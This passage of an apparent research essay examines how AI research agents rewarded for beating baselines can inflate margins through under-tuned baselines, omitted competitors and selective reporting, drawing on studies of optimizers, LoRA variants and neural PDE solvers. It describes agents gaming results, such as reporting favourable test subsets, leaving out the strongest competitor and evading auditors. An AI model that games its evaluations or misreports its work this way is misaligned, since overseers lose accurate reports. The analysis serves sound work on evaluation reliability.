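The shape of the error distribution matters as well as the size of the errors. Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution, which has light tails, and much more common in a heavy-tailed one. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is huge, it is usually because one of them is huge.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study how true value changes as one selects for higher and higher reward, when reward equals true value plus an error. If the error is independent of true value and has light enough tails, expected true value keeps growing, as long as true value has no upper limit. If the error has heavy tails and true value has much lighter ones, expected true value falls back to its average without selection, because very high rewards then come from very large errors.

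In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options. When the proxy's errors are normally distributed, this correlation shrinks towards zero very slowly as selection gets stricter. When the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, it can turn negative, so the highest scores go with worse outcomes. As a rough rule for safe selection, they suggest going no further than the top 14% when the overall correlation is 0.99. Selecting the top 1%, as when keeping the best of 100 attempts, requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

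Most neglected baselines lose a few points, but a few could plausibly score almost nothing because a training run diverged or a bug ruined the output. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts, and the true advantage and the ordinary errors both have a standard deviation of 1 point. The attempt with the largest margin would show about 4.6 points, of which about 2.3 would be real. If one baseline in a hundred also collapses and adds 40 points to the margin, the attempt with the largest margin will almost certainly be one of the ten or so with a collapsed baseline. Its margin will be about 42 points, but its true advantage will be only about 1.1 because it is the best of about ten attempts instead of 1,000.

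Ratios create heavy tails even without such a collapse. For a fixed method score M and baseline score B, the ratio M / B exceeds x whenever B is below M / x. If baseline scores near zero are possible, and about equally likely within that small range, doubling a large x only halves the probability of exceeding it, so the tail follows a power law. A difference in accuracy can't exceed 100 points, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But this limit offers little protection when true advantages are around 1 point.

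Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour during training. Kwa and colleagues prove that this doesn't solve the problem when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, because a model can get a very high average reward by making a rare, enormous reward slightly more common. An agent could behave normally in almost every attempt and get most of its reward from a few absurdly high ratios of its result to its baseline. Kwa and colleagues also found that the scores of two reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, but an agent's margins over its baseline would have to be measured before assuming the same of them.

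### Relative pay, and what restrains people

Economists have studied this problem in jobs where pay depends on outperforming others. Edward Lazear, in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), showed that workers who compete for a prize can gain by sabotaging their colleagues as well as by working harder, so a firm may do better with smaller pay gaps. Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy, in *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers* (1990), added that someone paid this way has a reason to seek a job among inept co-workers. Participants can also manipulate a baseline set by their own behavior, as in some US electricity markets that pay large customers to use less power than usual. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, cut back its own generator while the baseline was being set and bought extra power from the grid, then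 returned to normal and collected payments for the apparent reduction. The company agreed in 2013 to pay more than $12 million.

A defender of agent-run baselines can reply that human researchers have controlled their own baselines for decades, and machine learning has still made enormous progress. Reputation and review restrain these researchers, and so does the work of finding a misleading comparison that still looks credible. These restraints limit the damage, though Lipton and Steinhardt's examples show that they often fail.

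Effort deters agents less than it deters people. An agent can try dozens of competitors and datasets overnight without getting bored, and the simplest route, leaving the baseline untuned, takes less effort than honest work. Reputation hardly applies during training, because each attempt ends when the reward arrives and a later failure to replicate doesn't change that reward. The company that trains the agent has a reputation to protect, but that helps only if the company checks the baselines. Agents may also start with good habits learned from papers and textbooks that recommend fair comparisons, but a margin reward works against those habits.

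Review is the restraint most likely to carry over, provided it happens before the agent gets its reward and can change the amount. In a pilot study by Zhong and colleagues, agents worked directly with the original research code, and 5 of 12 tasks showed severe gaming, such as reporting only a favourable part of the test set. The researchers then rebuilt the tasks, kept the test data away from the agents, and had separate agents score and audit every run. The auditors flagged no gaming in the main experiment. This is encouraging, but people had also fixed the baselines by then, and the researchers weren't training the agents on the score, so the result doesn't show that an auditor would catch gaming by an agent that is rewarded in training for evading it.

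## How much an under-tuned baseline adds to the margin

The tuning gap is the score a baseline loses to poor tuning. It depends on how much the baseline's score changes with its settings and on how many settings the agent tries. A short calculation gives a rough estimate of the gap, and researchers in several fields have measured it by tuning old baselines properly.

### The expected best of n trials

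Tuning raises a score because only the best trial counts, and more trials make it more likely that one comes close to the best possible score. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes that researchers report the expected best score for each number of trials, as well as the best score they found. It derives this expected score for random search, in which each trial uses settings drawn at random.

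Let F(v) be the probability that one trial scores v or less. The best of n trials scores v or less only if all n of them do. Because the trials are independent, the probability of that is F(v) multiplied by itself n times, or F(v)^n. The expected best score is then

E[max] = ∫ v dF(v)^n

The expected best score from n trials is the average of all possible scores, each weighted by the probability that it is the best of the n. If scores are evenly spread between 70 and 80, the expected best is 70 + 10n/(n + 1). That gives 75 for one trial, 78 for four and 79 for nine, so the early trials help most.

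Nobody knows F exactly, so Dodge and colleagues estimate it from the trials a researcher has already run. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves that the resulting estimate of the expected best score is too low on average for any n above 1. With two trials that scored 70 and 80, it puts the expected best of two at 77.5, because it allows for drawing the same trial twice. Tang and colleagues instead average the best score over every group of n different trials, which gives 80 here. Checking a baseline with the older estimate would tend to underrate what more tuning could do for it. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) uses the same F(v)^n to put confidence bands around these curves.

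### Two identical methods with different tuning budgets

Suppose the new method and the baseline are the same program under two names, and that scores are normally distributed across settings with a standard deviation of 1 point. The agent divides 100 trials between them and reports the best score for each.

| Trials for the "new method" | Trials for the baseline | Expected margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
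| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 95 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 99 | 1 | 2.5 |

The best of 50 trials is about 2.25 points above average, and the best of 99 is about 2.5 above. If the agent starts with 50 trials for each and moves 49 from the baseline to its own method, its method gains only 0.25 points while the baseline, left with one trial, loses 2.25. Nine-tenths of the new margin comes from under-tuning the baseline. Giving the baseline ten trials instead of one removes more than half of that margin.

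An agent can get a larger margin by running 50 trials each of its own method and the baseline, then reporting its method's best score against the baseline's worst. Because scores are normally distributed, the best of 50 is on average about 2.25 points above the mean and the worst about 2.25 points below, so the expected margin is about 4.5 points.

What these points mean depends on why the scores vary. If the settings cause the variation, the best setting will still be better when rerun, and the margin is a tuning gap. If only the random seeds differ, the best trial was lucky, its advantage will disappear in a new run, and the margin is a selection gap. In most real searches, the margin is a mix of both gaps.

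### How much settings matter in practice

A standard deviation of 1 point is modest. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained one image classifier with 320 random combinations of settings, and its accuracy averaged 41.8% with a standard deviation of 24.3 points. Scores this spread out don't follow a normal curve, since accuracy can't go below zero and some settings ruin the training, but a baseline given a single random trial could clearly score tens of points lower than it would with tuning.

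A competent agent wouldn't choose settings at random. Anand and colleagues also gave 31 people two hours each to tune the same classifier on identical hardware with the same random seed. More experienced people got better results (a rank correlation of 0.60), but even the experts' results differed by up to 5 points. Everyone was trying to get the highest accuracy, so a baseline can easily end up several points too low unintentionally.

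Differences in tuning can also decide which method wins. Dodge and colleagues re-examined a paper that introduced a new model for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They estimated that matching the paper's reported scores would take about 2 random tuning trials for the simplest baseline and about 20 for the new model. With a larger budget, every model did substantially better than the paper had reported, and the best model depended on the budget. In a separate test on classifying film reviews by sentiment, a simple statistical model outperformed a neural network when each got fewer than ten trials, but the neural network did better with more.

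They conclude from this that if the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, giving it more tuning would not change the result, but if the method with the larger budget wins, either the method or the budget could be the reason. A reader has to know both budgets to apply this rule, and only 10% of the 50 papers they sampled from a 2018 conference reported the number of trials.

### The optimizer study

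The most thorough measurement of a tuning gap concerns optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters (its internal numbers) during training. AdamW has long been the standard choice for language models, and developers of newer optimizers have often claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, including Muon, Soap, Lion and Sophia. They trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 1 to 8 times as much text as a common rule of thumb recommends, which is about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter.

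They tuned all eleven optimizers by the same procedure, which had three phases:

1. For six combinations of model size and data, they tuned every hyperparameter, one at a time. They tried each value on a grid and kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, then went through the list again until nothing helped. In one example, a longer warm-up (the period in which the learning rate rises) and a smaller batch size cut AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263.
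2. They worked out which hyperparameters need different values as the model or dataset grows. For AdamW there were four, and for Muon only the learning rate. They retuned just these for six more combinations.
3. They fitted a formula to the best settings from all 12 combinations and used it to predict good settings for the model with 1.2 billion parameters. To check the formula, they also ran the full search for AdamW at that size. The predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

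The speedup was the estimated amount of data AdamW would need to reach another optimizer's loss, divided by the amount that optimizer used.

None of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Muon and Soap were about 1.3 times as fast on small models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, their lower loss no longer led to better results on standard tests. With the most training data, AdamW averaged 67.15 across ten tests and Muon 66.98.

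The learning rate accounts for much of the difference from the earlier claims. Several of the earlier papers used an AdamW baseline from the published GPT-3 recipe, with a learning rate of 0.0006 or less. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. That speedup is as large as the gains many developers reported for new algorithms.

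Soap's developers were among the few to tune AdamW separately, and they claimed a 1.4× speedup, close to the 1.2× to 1.3× that Wen and colleagues measured. The developers of the Kimi models claimed 2× for Muon, but they used what Wen and colleagues call a notably low learning rate for AdamW.

If a paper claims 2× and the true figure is 1.3×, the claim is too high by a factor of 2 / 1.3, or about 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, where these factors add, the true advantage is 38% of the claim. If the true figure is 1.1×, it is 14%. Poor tuning explains only part of the excess, because some of the earlier papers also compared models partway through training, when the ranking can still change. Tuning doesn't explain the drop from 1.3× to 1.1×, since Wen and colleagues used a well-tuned AdamW at every model size.

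The weak baseline seems to have been unintentional. Sophia's developers did tune AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data. This made high learning rates unstable, so the best value they could find was low. Several later papers used similar baselines, although the first version of one reported that AdamW did much better with a higher learning rate. An agent that copies its baseline settings from the literature could inherit the same kind of mistake.

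### How large the real advantage is

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute how quickly the advantage shrinks. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, they tuned each optimizer, including AdamW, on a model with 190 million parameters, then used theoretical rules to adjust the settings for larger models. Muon, Soap and a related optimizer called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, its advantage at the largest size fell below 1.1 times. They suspect that badly chosen settings for large models are the main reason studies disagree.

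Poor tuning of the new method can also hide a real advantage. However, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again found a gain of only about 10% for standard Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, and 20% to 30% for a modified version. The true figure may be anywhere from 1.1× to 1.4×, which is too low to support a claim of 2×.

Speedups are very sensitive to tuning because a language model's loss falls so slowly as compute increases. Qiu and colleagues note that if loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, then

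relative change in compute ≈ relative change in loss / 0.05

A 2% difference in loss therefore corresponds to a 40% difference in compute. By the same rule, the 1.1% reduction in AdamW's loss from a longer warm-up and a smaller batch corresponds to about 21% in compute. So a baseline can be within a percent or two of its best loss and still add a lot to a speedup.

The gap also depends on how sensitive the baseline is to its settings. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) calculates how far a randomly chosen setting falls short of the best one in a fixed pool. The expected shortfall was 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW, although tuned Muon won every main comparison on equal amounts of data. If Muon replaces AdamW as the usual baseline, an agent that tries only one random setting for it could gain nearly twice as much from under-tuning.

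### Why shared settings are not a fair comparison

Giving both methods the same settings can make a comparison unfair, even though it changes only one thing at a time, because the same number can have a different effect in each method. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay, a setting that pulls the model's parameters towards zero, was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. In both algorithms, the strength of the pull at each step is the weight decay multiplied by the learning rate, so the same weight decay has a weaker effect on a method that needs a lower learning rate.

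*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows how much shared settings can distort a comparison. The study covered LoRA, which adapts a language model to a new task by training a small set of added parameters, and nine variants proposed as improvements. Of 64 earlier papers on such variants, 46 reported results at one fixed learning rate. When Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, the best scores were all within 1% to 2% of each other.

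The table below gives their results for standard LoRA and one variant, PiSSA, on mathematics problems. Every row uses the same model and batch size, and the scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000063 for both | 13.23 | 18.11 | +4.88 |
| 0.0002 for both | 17.54 | 20.68 | +3.14 |
| 0.00063 for both | 20.46 | 19.11 | −1.35 |
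| 0.0011 for both | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
| Best for each | 20.46 | 20.68 | +0.22 |

When each method uses its best learning rate, the difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs. When both use the same learning rate, either can win by more than 4 points. An agent that proposed PiSSA could report the first row and truthfully say that both methods had identical settings. An even lower learning rate can produce a larger gap. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that at a shared rate of 0.000001, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.06 and standard LoRA scored 52.82. It attributes this lead to unsuitable settings.

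Lee and colleagues explain the different learning rates by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends. Take a simple loss of ½λw², where w is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. Its slope is λw, so a training step with learning rate η changes the distance from w to

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

If η = 1/λ, one step reaches the minimum. If η is greater than 2/λ, every step overshoots and ends further from the minimum than it started.

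Suppose the baseline has a curvature of 1 and the new method a curvature of 10, so that no single learning rate suits both. At a rate of 0.1, the new method reaches its minimum in one step, while the baseline covers only a tenth of its remaining distance per step. At a rate of 1, the baseline reaches its minimum in one step, but the new method's distance from its minimum grows ninefold with each step.

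Real models are far more complicated than this picture, but the measurements broadly agree with it. PiSSA starts with about ten times LoRA's curvature and needs a learning rate about ten times lower. The match is looser for two other variants, which start with up to 100 times the curvature and need a rate about 18 times lower.

These results don't prove that every LoRA variant is worthless. Lee and colleagues point out that the developers of one variant not included in the study reported a gain of about 2% after searching widely over learning rates.

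### Larger gaps in other fields

The gap can be much larger when the baseline is a rough first attempt. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) describes a search that made a small GPU program 10.6 times as fast as the naive version in its starting file, but only 2.03 times as fast as the better version the search had improved on. The remaining factor of 5.2 came from using the naive version as the baseline.

*When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) reports a similar correction to its own results. An earlier version found gains of about 41 points on three audio datasets over a simple, untuned baseline. On one of them, the baseline scored 0.55 and the new system about 0.97. A stronger, properly tuned baseline scored about 0.90, which reduced the margin from 42 points to 7. Part of this reduction was an omission gap, because the researchers both switched to a stronger baseline and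 tuned it.

Error ratios can be even more misleading. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026), which tests neural networks that simulate physical systems, reports that comparing a carefully tuned model with a barely tuned one can change the apparent gap by orders of magnitude. The paper advises against treating even its own tuned scores as targets to beat when claiming a better design, since further tuning might improve them.

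### How often published baselines are too weak

Researchers usually re-examine baselines in fields where they already suspect a problem, so these cases don't show how common weak baselines are. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) gives a broader count for one field, machine learning on networks such as molecules or citation links. Ritzert used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers, then checked whether another paper had already published a better score for the same method on the same dataset.

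In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method had a significantly worse result than an earlier paper had reported for it. Among individual results, 16.8% were significantly worse than one in an earlier paper, or 24.8% if later papers are included in the comparison. The percentage of papers is much higher because a paper is counted if even one of its results is weak. If each result had an independent 16.8% chance of being weak, a paper with six results would have a 67% chance of including at least one.

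Ritzert also measured how serious the differences were, using the best score of any method on the same dataset as a reference:

share of the distance closed = |paper's score − better published score| / |paper's score − best score of any method|

Suppose a paper reports a score of 80 for a baseline, another paper had already got 86 with the same baseline, and the best method scores 90. Using 86 instead of 80 closes 60% of the gap to the best method. Using the better result would have moved 38.5% of the scores that were too low at least halfway to the best known score. In one case, a simple method turned out to be the best on a dataset whose original paper had reported a much lower score for that method.

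Some of the 67.1% is probably due to chance. The better published score is the best of several attempts, so luck tends to raise it, as it does the best of n trials. Ritzert's test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding an earlier result better, and it doesn't correct for repeated comparisons. With 20 earlier results for the same method, the chance that at least one looks better by luck could be as high as 40%. When neither paper reports a standard deviation, the analysis treats any difference as significant. It also matches methods by name, although two papers may use the same name for slightly different versions.

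Other errors push the figure down. In a check on ten papers, the extraction was 99.2% accurate but found only 63.9% of the results it should have, so it must have missed some better scores. Chance is also unlikely to explain the results that would have moved more than halfway to the best known score. Weak baselines are common in this field, though the exact figure is uncertain.

Ritzert's data can't show why the baselines were weak. A researcher who ran out of compute, used old code, copied an outdated number or deliberately stopped tuning early could produce the same entry in a table. The data also don't show whether the new methods were tuned better than the baselines. If a research group tuned both badly, its margins might still be roughly right. Weak results were less common on a group of datasets with a public, manually maintained leaderboard, where anyone can look up the best known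 scores. This suggests that at least some of the problem is due to ignorance or lack of care.

### Neglect, intent and Goodhart's law

How a weak baseline relates to Goodhart's law depends on whether the agent deliberately weakens it or just neglects it. Reporting the worst of 50 baseline trials resembles the causal variant of the law. In the example with a standard deviation of 1 point, this produces an average margin of 4.5 points between two identical methods.

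Neglect leads to the regressional variant when a developer selects the attempts with the largest margins. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, each with a method exactly as good as the baseline. In each attempt it tunes its own method with 50 trials and runs the baseline once, at whatever settings seem reasonable. The margins average 2.25 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.1, mostly because the result of the single baseline run varies. The largest of the 100 margins will be about 2.25 + 2.5 × 1.1, or 5 points.

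That is slightly more than the agent would get on average by deliberately reporting the worst of 50 baseline trials. A developer who keeps only the attempt with the largest margin can therefore end up with a baseline as weak as a dishonest agent's, even though nobody chose a bad result on purpose. Looking for signs of deception would not catch this, but retuning the baseline would remove the gap in both cases.

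## How much leaving out the strongest competitor adds

An agent can tune every baseline properly and report every score correctly but still publish a misleading comparison if it leaves out the method that would have won. This creates an omission gap even when the tuning gap is zero.

### An example with four competitors

In the invented example from earlier, the new method scores 80, the strongest competitor 81 and another competitor 79. Suppose there are also two weaker known methods that score 75 and 70. The agent has tuned all four competitors and only has to decide which ones to report.

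| Competitors reported | New method's rank | Margin over the best one reported | Omission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81, 79, 75, 70 | 2nd of 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 79, 75, 70 | 1st of 4 | +1 | 2 |
| 75, 70 | 1st of 3 | +5 | 6 |
| 70 | 1st of 2 | +10 | 11 |

The true advantage is −1 in every row. Only the best reported competitor affects the margin, so an agent can add any number of weak methods without making its own method look worse. The table with 79, 75 and 70 looks thorough, but it shows a win only because it leaves out one competitor.

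The omission gap also appears if the agent picks competitors at random, without knowing which are strong. If it picks one, that competitor scores 76.25 on average, so the average gap is 4.75 points. The average gap falls to about 1.7 points with two competitors and 0.5 with three. Random selection can raise the margin but never lower it. Reinforcement learning on the margin would therefore favour attempts that happened to leave out the competitor scoring 81, just as it favours attempts that happened to skip tuning.

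### Why omission is cheap and hard to see

An agent that under-tunes a baseline still has to get it working and run it at least once. Leaving the baseline out requires no experiment, and the agent can use the saved compute for its own method.

A missing competitor is also harder to detect than a badly run baseline. Ritzert could find weak scores in graph machine learning by looking up better published scores for the same method. When a competitor is missing, there is no score to compare, so a reader has to know that it exists, that it applies to the same task and that it would probably do well. This is easy in a small field with a public leaderboard and hard on a new question.

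*ScholarPeer* (2026), a system of AI agents that reviews papers, gives this job to a separate agent instructed to find what the authors are hiding. The agent must identify the paper's field, search the previous three years of research for strong methods and important datasets that the paper lacks, and explain why each one matters. It needs the search because the paper alone doesn't show what is missing. It may only name work published before a cutoff date, since authors can't compare with a method that doesn't exist yet.

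Asking an agent to justify its choice of baselines helps less. *REFORMS* has an item where researchers do this, but an agent could write a sensible justification for comparing with the baselines that scored 79, 75 and 70 without mentioning the one that scored 81.

### Competitors that go missing by accident

An agent may leave out the strongest competitor because it never found that method. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, gave seven language models the task description, related work and method from 300 machine learning papers and asked them to plan the experiments. GPT-5.2, one of the seven, scored each plan against the original paper's. No model averaged more than 2.29 out of 5 for its choice of baselines. Web search didn't significantly change the overall quality of the plans for five of the seven models. Choosing datasets, baselines and metrics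 in a separate step, with structured search tools, raised the combined score for those three choices by an average of 1.2 points out of 15.

These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The scores measure agreement with the baselines in the original papers, and those papers may have missed the strongest competitor.

Specialised tools have trouble with this too. *AgentExpt* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a database that links 108,825 AI papers to the baselines they used, and a system trained to recommend baselines from a summary of a paper's abstract. The system's top 20 suggestions included only 45% of the baselines the paper actually used. Li and colleagues warn that a system trained on past usage can favour popular methods, and that their database misses anything released after its last update. A recent method that few people have used yet could easily be the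 strongest competitor.

Sometimes the agent knows about the competitor but can't easily run it. The links to code repositories in the database are only 13% complete, although some of the missing code may exist elsewhere. Without code, the agent has to rebuild the method from its description. *REFORMS* cites Edward Raff's attempt to reproduce 255 machine learning papers from their text alone, which failed for 93 of them.

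Researchers can state which competitors they left out and why, so that readers can judge how much the omissions matter. *PaperOrchestra* (2026), which presents a system for writing research papers, lists the existing systems it left out of its comparison and gives a reason for each. One had no public code that others could run, and another needed inputs that the test did not provide.

Limited compute is another innocent reason to leave out the strongest competitor. If that competitor needs eight GPUs for a week and the agent has one GPU for a day, leaving it out may be the only option. But strong methods often need a lot of compute, so the limit will tend to exclude the competitors that would shrink the margin.

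*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these omissions in 117 computer science papers that three AI agents wrote on their own. One paper on data cleaning closely resembled an existing method, ShapleyPipe, but did not cite it or compare against it. In about 24% of the papers, the experiments did not match the plan, for instance because a planned baseline was missing from the code. Kimi Code, the agent that planned the most experiments per paper, also departed from its plans most often.

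All three agents tended to compare with older baselines, even when they named newer ones in their own related-work sections, so poor search can't explain those cases. Their guidelines included an instruction to read the newest papers first and a warning that missing baselines are a common failure. The agents weren't rewarded for their margins over the baselines, so the habit may come from cost, missing code or imitation of human papers. Rewarding the margin would strengthen the habit whatever its cause.

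### Neural networks against standard solvers

Many human researchers have also left out strong competitors. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as a fluid's speed and pressure vary over space and time. Engineers solve them with numerical methods that specialists have improved for decades. Machine learning researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solutions faster.

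McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, searched for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed or cost with a standard solver's. They found 82. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard solver, 4 reported doing worse and 2 had similar or mixed results. They then checked the 76 winning claims against two rules for a fair comparison:

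- The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time.
- The standard solver must be an efficient one for that equation.

The equal-accuracy rule matters because a standard solver can trade accuracy for speed. It divides space into a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate answer. In two dimensions, halving the resolution in each direction leaves a quarter as many cells and often allows time steps twice as long, so the work can fall about eightfold. If a neural network gives a rough answer and the standard solver a very precise one, the difference in running time doesn't show which method is better. McGreivy and Hakim point out that when accuracy differs, even a method compared with itself could look orders of magnitude faster.

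One of the most cited articles, on a network called the Fourier neural operator, reported that the network took 0.005 seconds and the standard solver 2.2 seconds, a ratio of 440, but the solver's answer was more accurate. McGreivy and Hakim compared the network with a different standard method, run on a coarse grid so that the accuracy matched, and found the network about 7 times as fast. The network was also running on a GPU, while their method ran on a laptop's CPU.

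By their count, 60 of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule and so had a weak baseline. Of the rest, 14 followed both rules and 2 were uncertain.

The entries for the 60 articles show that 25 broke the efficiency rule, mostly by comparing against a much slower method than the best one known for the equation, which is an omission gap. The other 35 broke only the equal-accuracy rule. Those cases are closer to a tuning gap, because grid resolution is a setting of the solver. About a third of all the articles reviewed therefore left out a clearly better competitor, and McGreivy and Hakim suspected the same of eight more but could not confirm it.

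### Ten comparisons with stronger solvers

McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparisons from ten articles with stronger baselines. In nine of the ten, the new baseline was at least 100 times as fast as the original one. In seven, it beat the neural network. These are four of the ten:

| Original claim for the neural network | Problem with the original baseline | Result against the stronger baseline |
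|---|---|---|
| up to 1,000× faster | unequal accuracy | 7× faster |
| 24× faster | unequal accuracy | 10× slower |
| up to 80× faster | inefficient solver | slightly slower |
| up to 12× faster | inefficient solver | 35× to 500× slower |

On a logarithmic scale, the true advantage in the top row is 28% of the claimed advantage. In the other three rows, the gap is larger than the claimed advantage.

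The article that claimed up to 80× is a good example of omission because it followed the equal-accuracy rule. It compared against one family of standard solvers, but another family is much faster on that problem. The same researchers later tested the faster kind and found that it beat a similar neural network, so they probably had not hidden it on purpose.

The seven out of ten is not an estimate for the whole field, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited articles on one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes. They also had to judge which solvers count as efficient, and both work on numerical methods. But they gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure, and they emailed every article's authors. They received 15 replies, six of which disagreed, and changed six of their 76 ratings in response.

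They blame the problem partly on a lack of expertise, since even people who have developed solvers for years find it hard to predict which one will be fastest on a given equation. But to a large extent they blame the many choices researchers have in designing and reporting experiments, combined with a bias towards the positive results that the field rewards. An AI agent may know the numerical literature better than most machine learning researchers do, but a margin reward gives it an even more direct incentive to ignore what it knows.

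Researchers can also leave out the comparison entirely. McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 articles on a type of neural network that specialists know to be slower than standard solvers. Only 7 reported how its speed or computing requirements compared with a standard solver's.

### The largest claims had the weakest baselines

McGreivy and Hakim observe that articles with more impressive results were more likely to have weak baselines. The largest numerical speedup among the articles that passed both rules was 4× to 5×, while the claimed speedups in articles with weak baselines reached 1,000,000×. A developer who ranked the 76 articles by claimed speedup and kept the top ten would keep only articles with weak baselines.

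This fits the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops tracking its target at extreme values. Suppose a neural network is 3 times as fast as the best solver, so a fair test would report a speedup near 3. If the solver instead runs at eight times the necessary resolution in each of two dimensions, with time steps eight times shorter to match, it does about 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 times the necessary work, and the reported speedup becomes about 1,500. Most of that figure comes from the overly fine grid, whereas a speedup of 2× or 4× may reflect a real difference between the methods.

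The regressional variant could produce a similar pattern, although a larger margin would then still tend to mean a better method. The review can't fully separate the two, since McGreivy and Hakim re-ran only ten comparisons. Those ten also don't show that the largest claims came from the worst methods. The size of a claim was a good warning of a weak baseline but a poor guide to the method's quality. Two networks with claimed speedups of about 1,000× were still 7 times as fast as the stronger baseline, while the one with a claimed 12× lost badly.

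### Simple baselines built by an AI agent

A reader who suspects an omission can look for the missing method or build a competitor from scratch. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent can build one. They collected 36 prediction tasks from studies published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. Each study had proposed a deep learning method, for instance to predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein.

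For each task, Claude Opus 5 received the training data and wrote one program to make the predictions. The program could run for up to 30 minutes on ordinary processors and could not use pretrained models. A separate program compared the predictions with answers the agent could not see. Ellington and colleagues repeated this five times per task and used the median score.

Each simple baseline's score is the share of the published method's gain over a trivial predictor that the baseline recovered. The trivial predictor does something like always guessing the average. Across the 36 tasks, the median share was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. On 12 tasks, the simple baseline matched or beat the published method.

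One of the studies tested a method for predicting where cells attach phosphate groups to proteins. Guessing would score 0.50 on its metric, and the published method scored 0.95. A competitor that recovered 95.5% of that gain would score about 0.93. If researchers compared the published method only with guessing, they would report a margin of 0.45. About 0.43 of that would be the omission gap, the part of the margin that comes from leaving out the competitor.

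That calculation is hypothetical. Ellington and colleagues compared their baselines with the published methods' scores, not with the baselines in the original articles, so they didn't measure how many of those articles left out a strong competitor.

The baselines were also not always simple. The agent had instructions to build a reasonable baseline, and 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. The task descriptions usually included the published score, so the agent often knew what it had to reach. Another 23 attempts produced no usable predictions. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but doesn't change the median. On six tasks, all involving raw data such as genetic sequences or the positions of atoms, the baseline recovered less than half of the gain.

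The agent needed very little knowledge of the literature. In a separate test on nine tasks, the median share was 0.88 when the agent could read the full article and 0.82 when it had only the data and a task specification. A reviewer could therefore use such an agent to check a comparison without knowing which competitor is missing.

However, this check only finds large omissions. Suppose the agent builds a simple baseline that scores 78 in the example with four competitors. If a report compares the new method only with the competitor that scored 70, adding this baseline reduces the margin from 10 to 2. If a report leaves out only the competitor that scored 81, the margin stays at 1, because the baseline is weaker than the competitor with 79 that is already in the table.

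The study also found that on many prediction tasks, a current agent can build a strong competitor in a single attempt when asked, which weakens the excuse that a strong baseline is too hard for an agent to build. But nobody was rewarding Claude for beating the baseline, so the result doesn't show what an agent would do if a strong baseline lowered its reward.

### Why a matched score doesn't make a method worthless

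A defender of the published methods can reply that accuracy on one test is only part of a method's value. Ellington and colleagues agree that matching a score doesn't show whether a method is easier to interpret or gives more scientific insight. A new method may also work better on other data, or improve later in ways the simple one can't. The remaining 4.5% of the gain may matter a lot if it covers the hardest cases. On 24 of the 36 tasks, the published method scored higher than the typical simple baseline.

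McGreivy and Hakim similarly argue that journals should not reject an article because its method fails to beat the baseline, but can reject it for making an unfair comparison.

This is a good defence of the methods, but it doesn't justify using the margin as a reward. If a simple competitor matches the new method's score, the true advantage on that score is zero, and a reward of +10 for beating a weaker method is wrong, however useful the new method is in other ways. A developer who wants methods that are interpretable or work on new data has to measure those qualities separately.

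## How much the choice of datasets and metrics adds

Even an agent that tunes the strongest competitor properly can inflate its margin by choosing which datasets and metrics to report. A new method usually beats a competitor on some datasets and loses on others, even when the two are equally good on average. An agent that sees all the results first can report only the wins, which creates the selection gap.

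### The best four of thirteen

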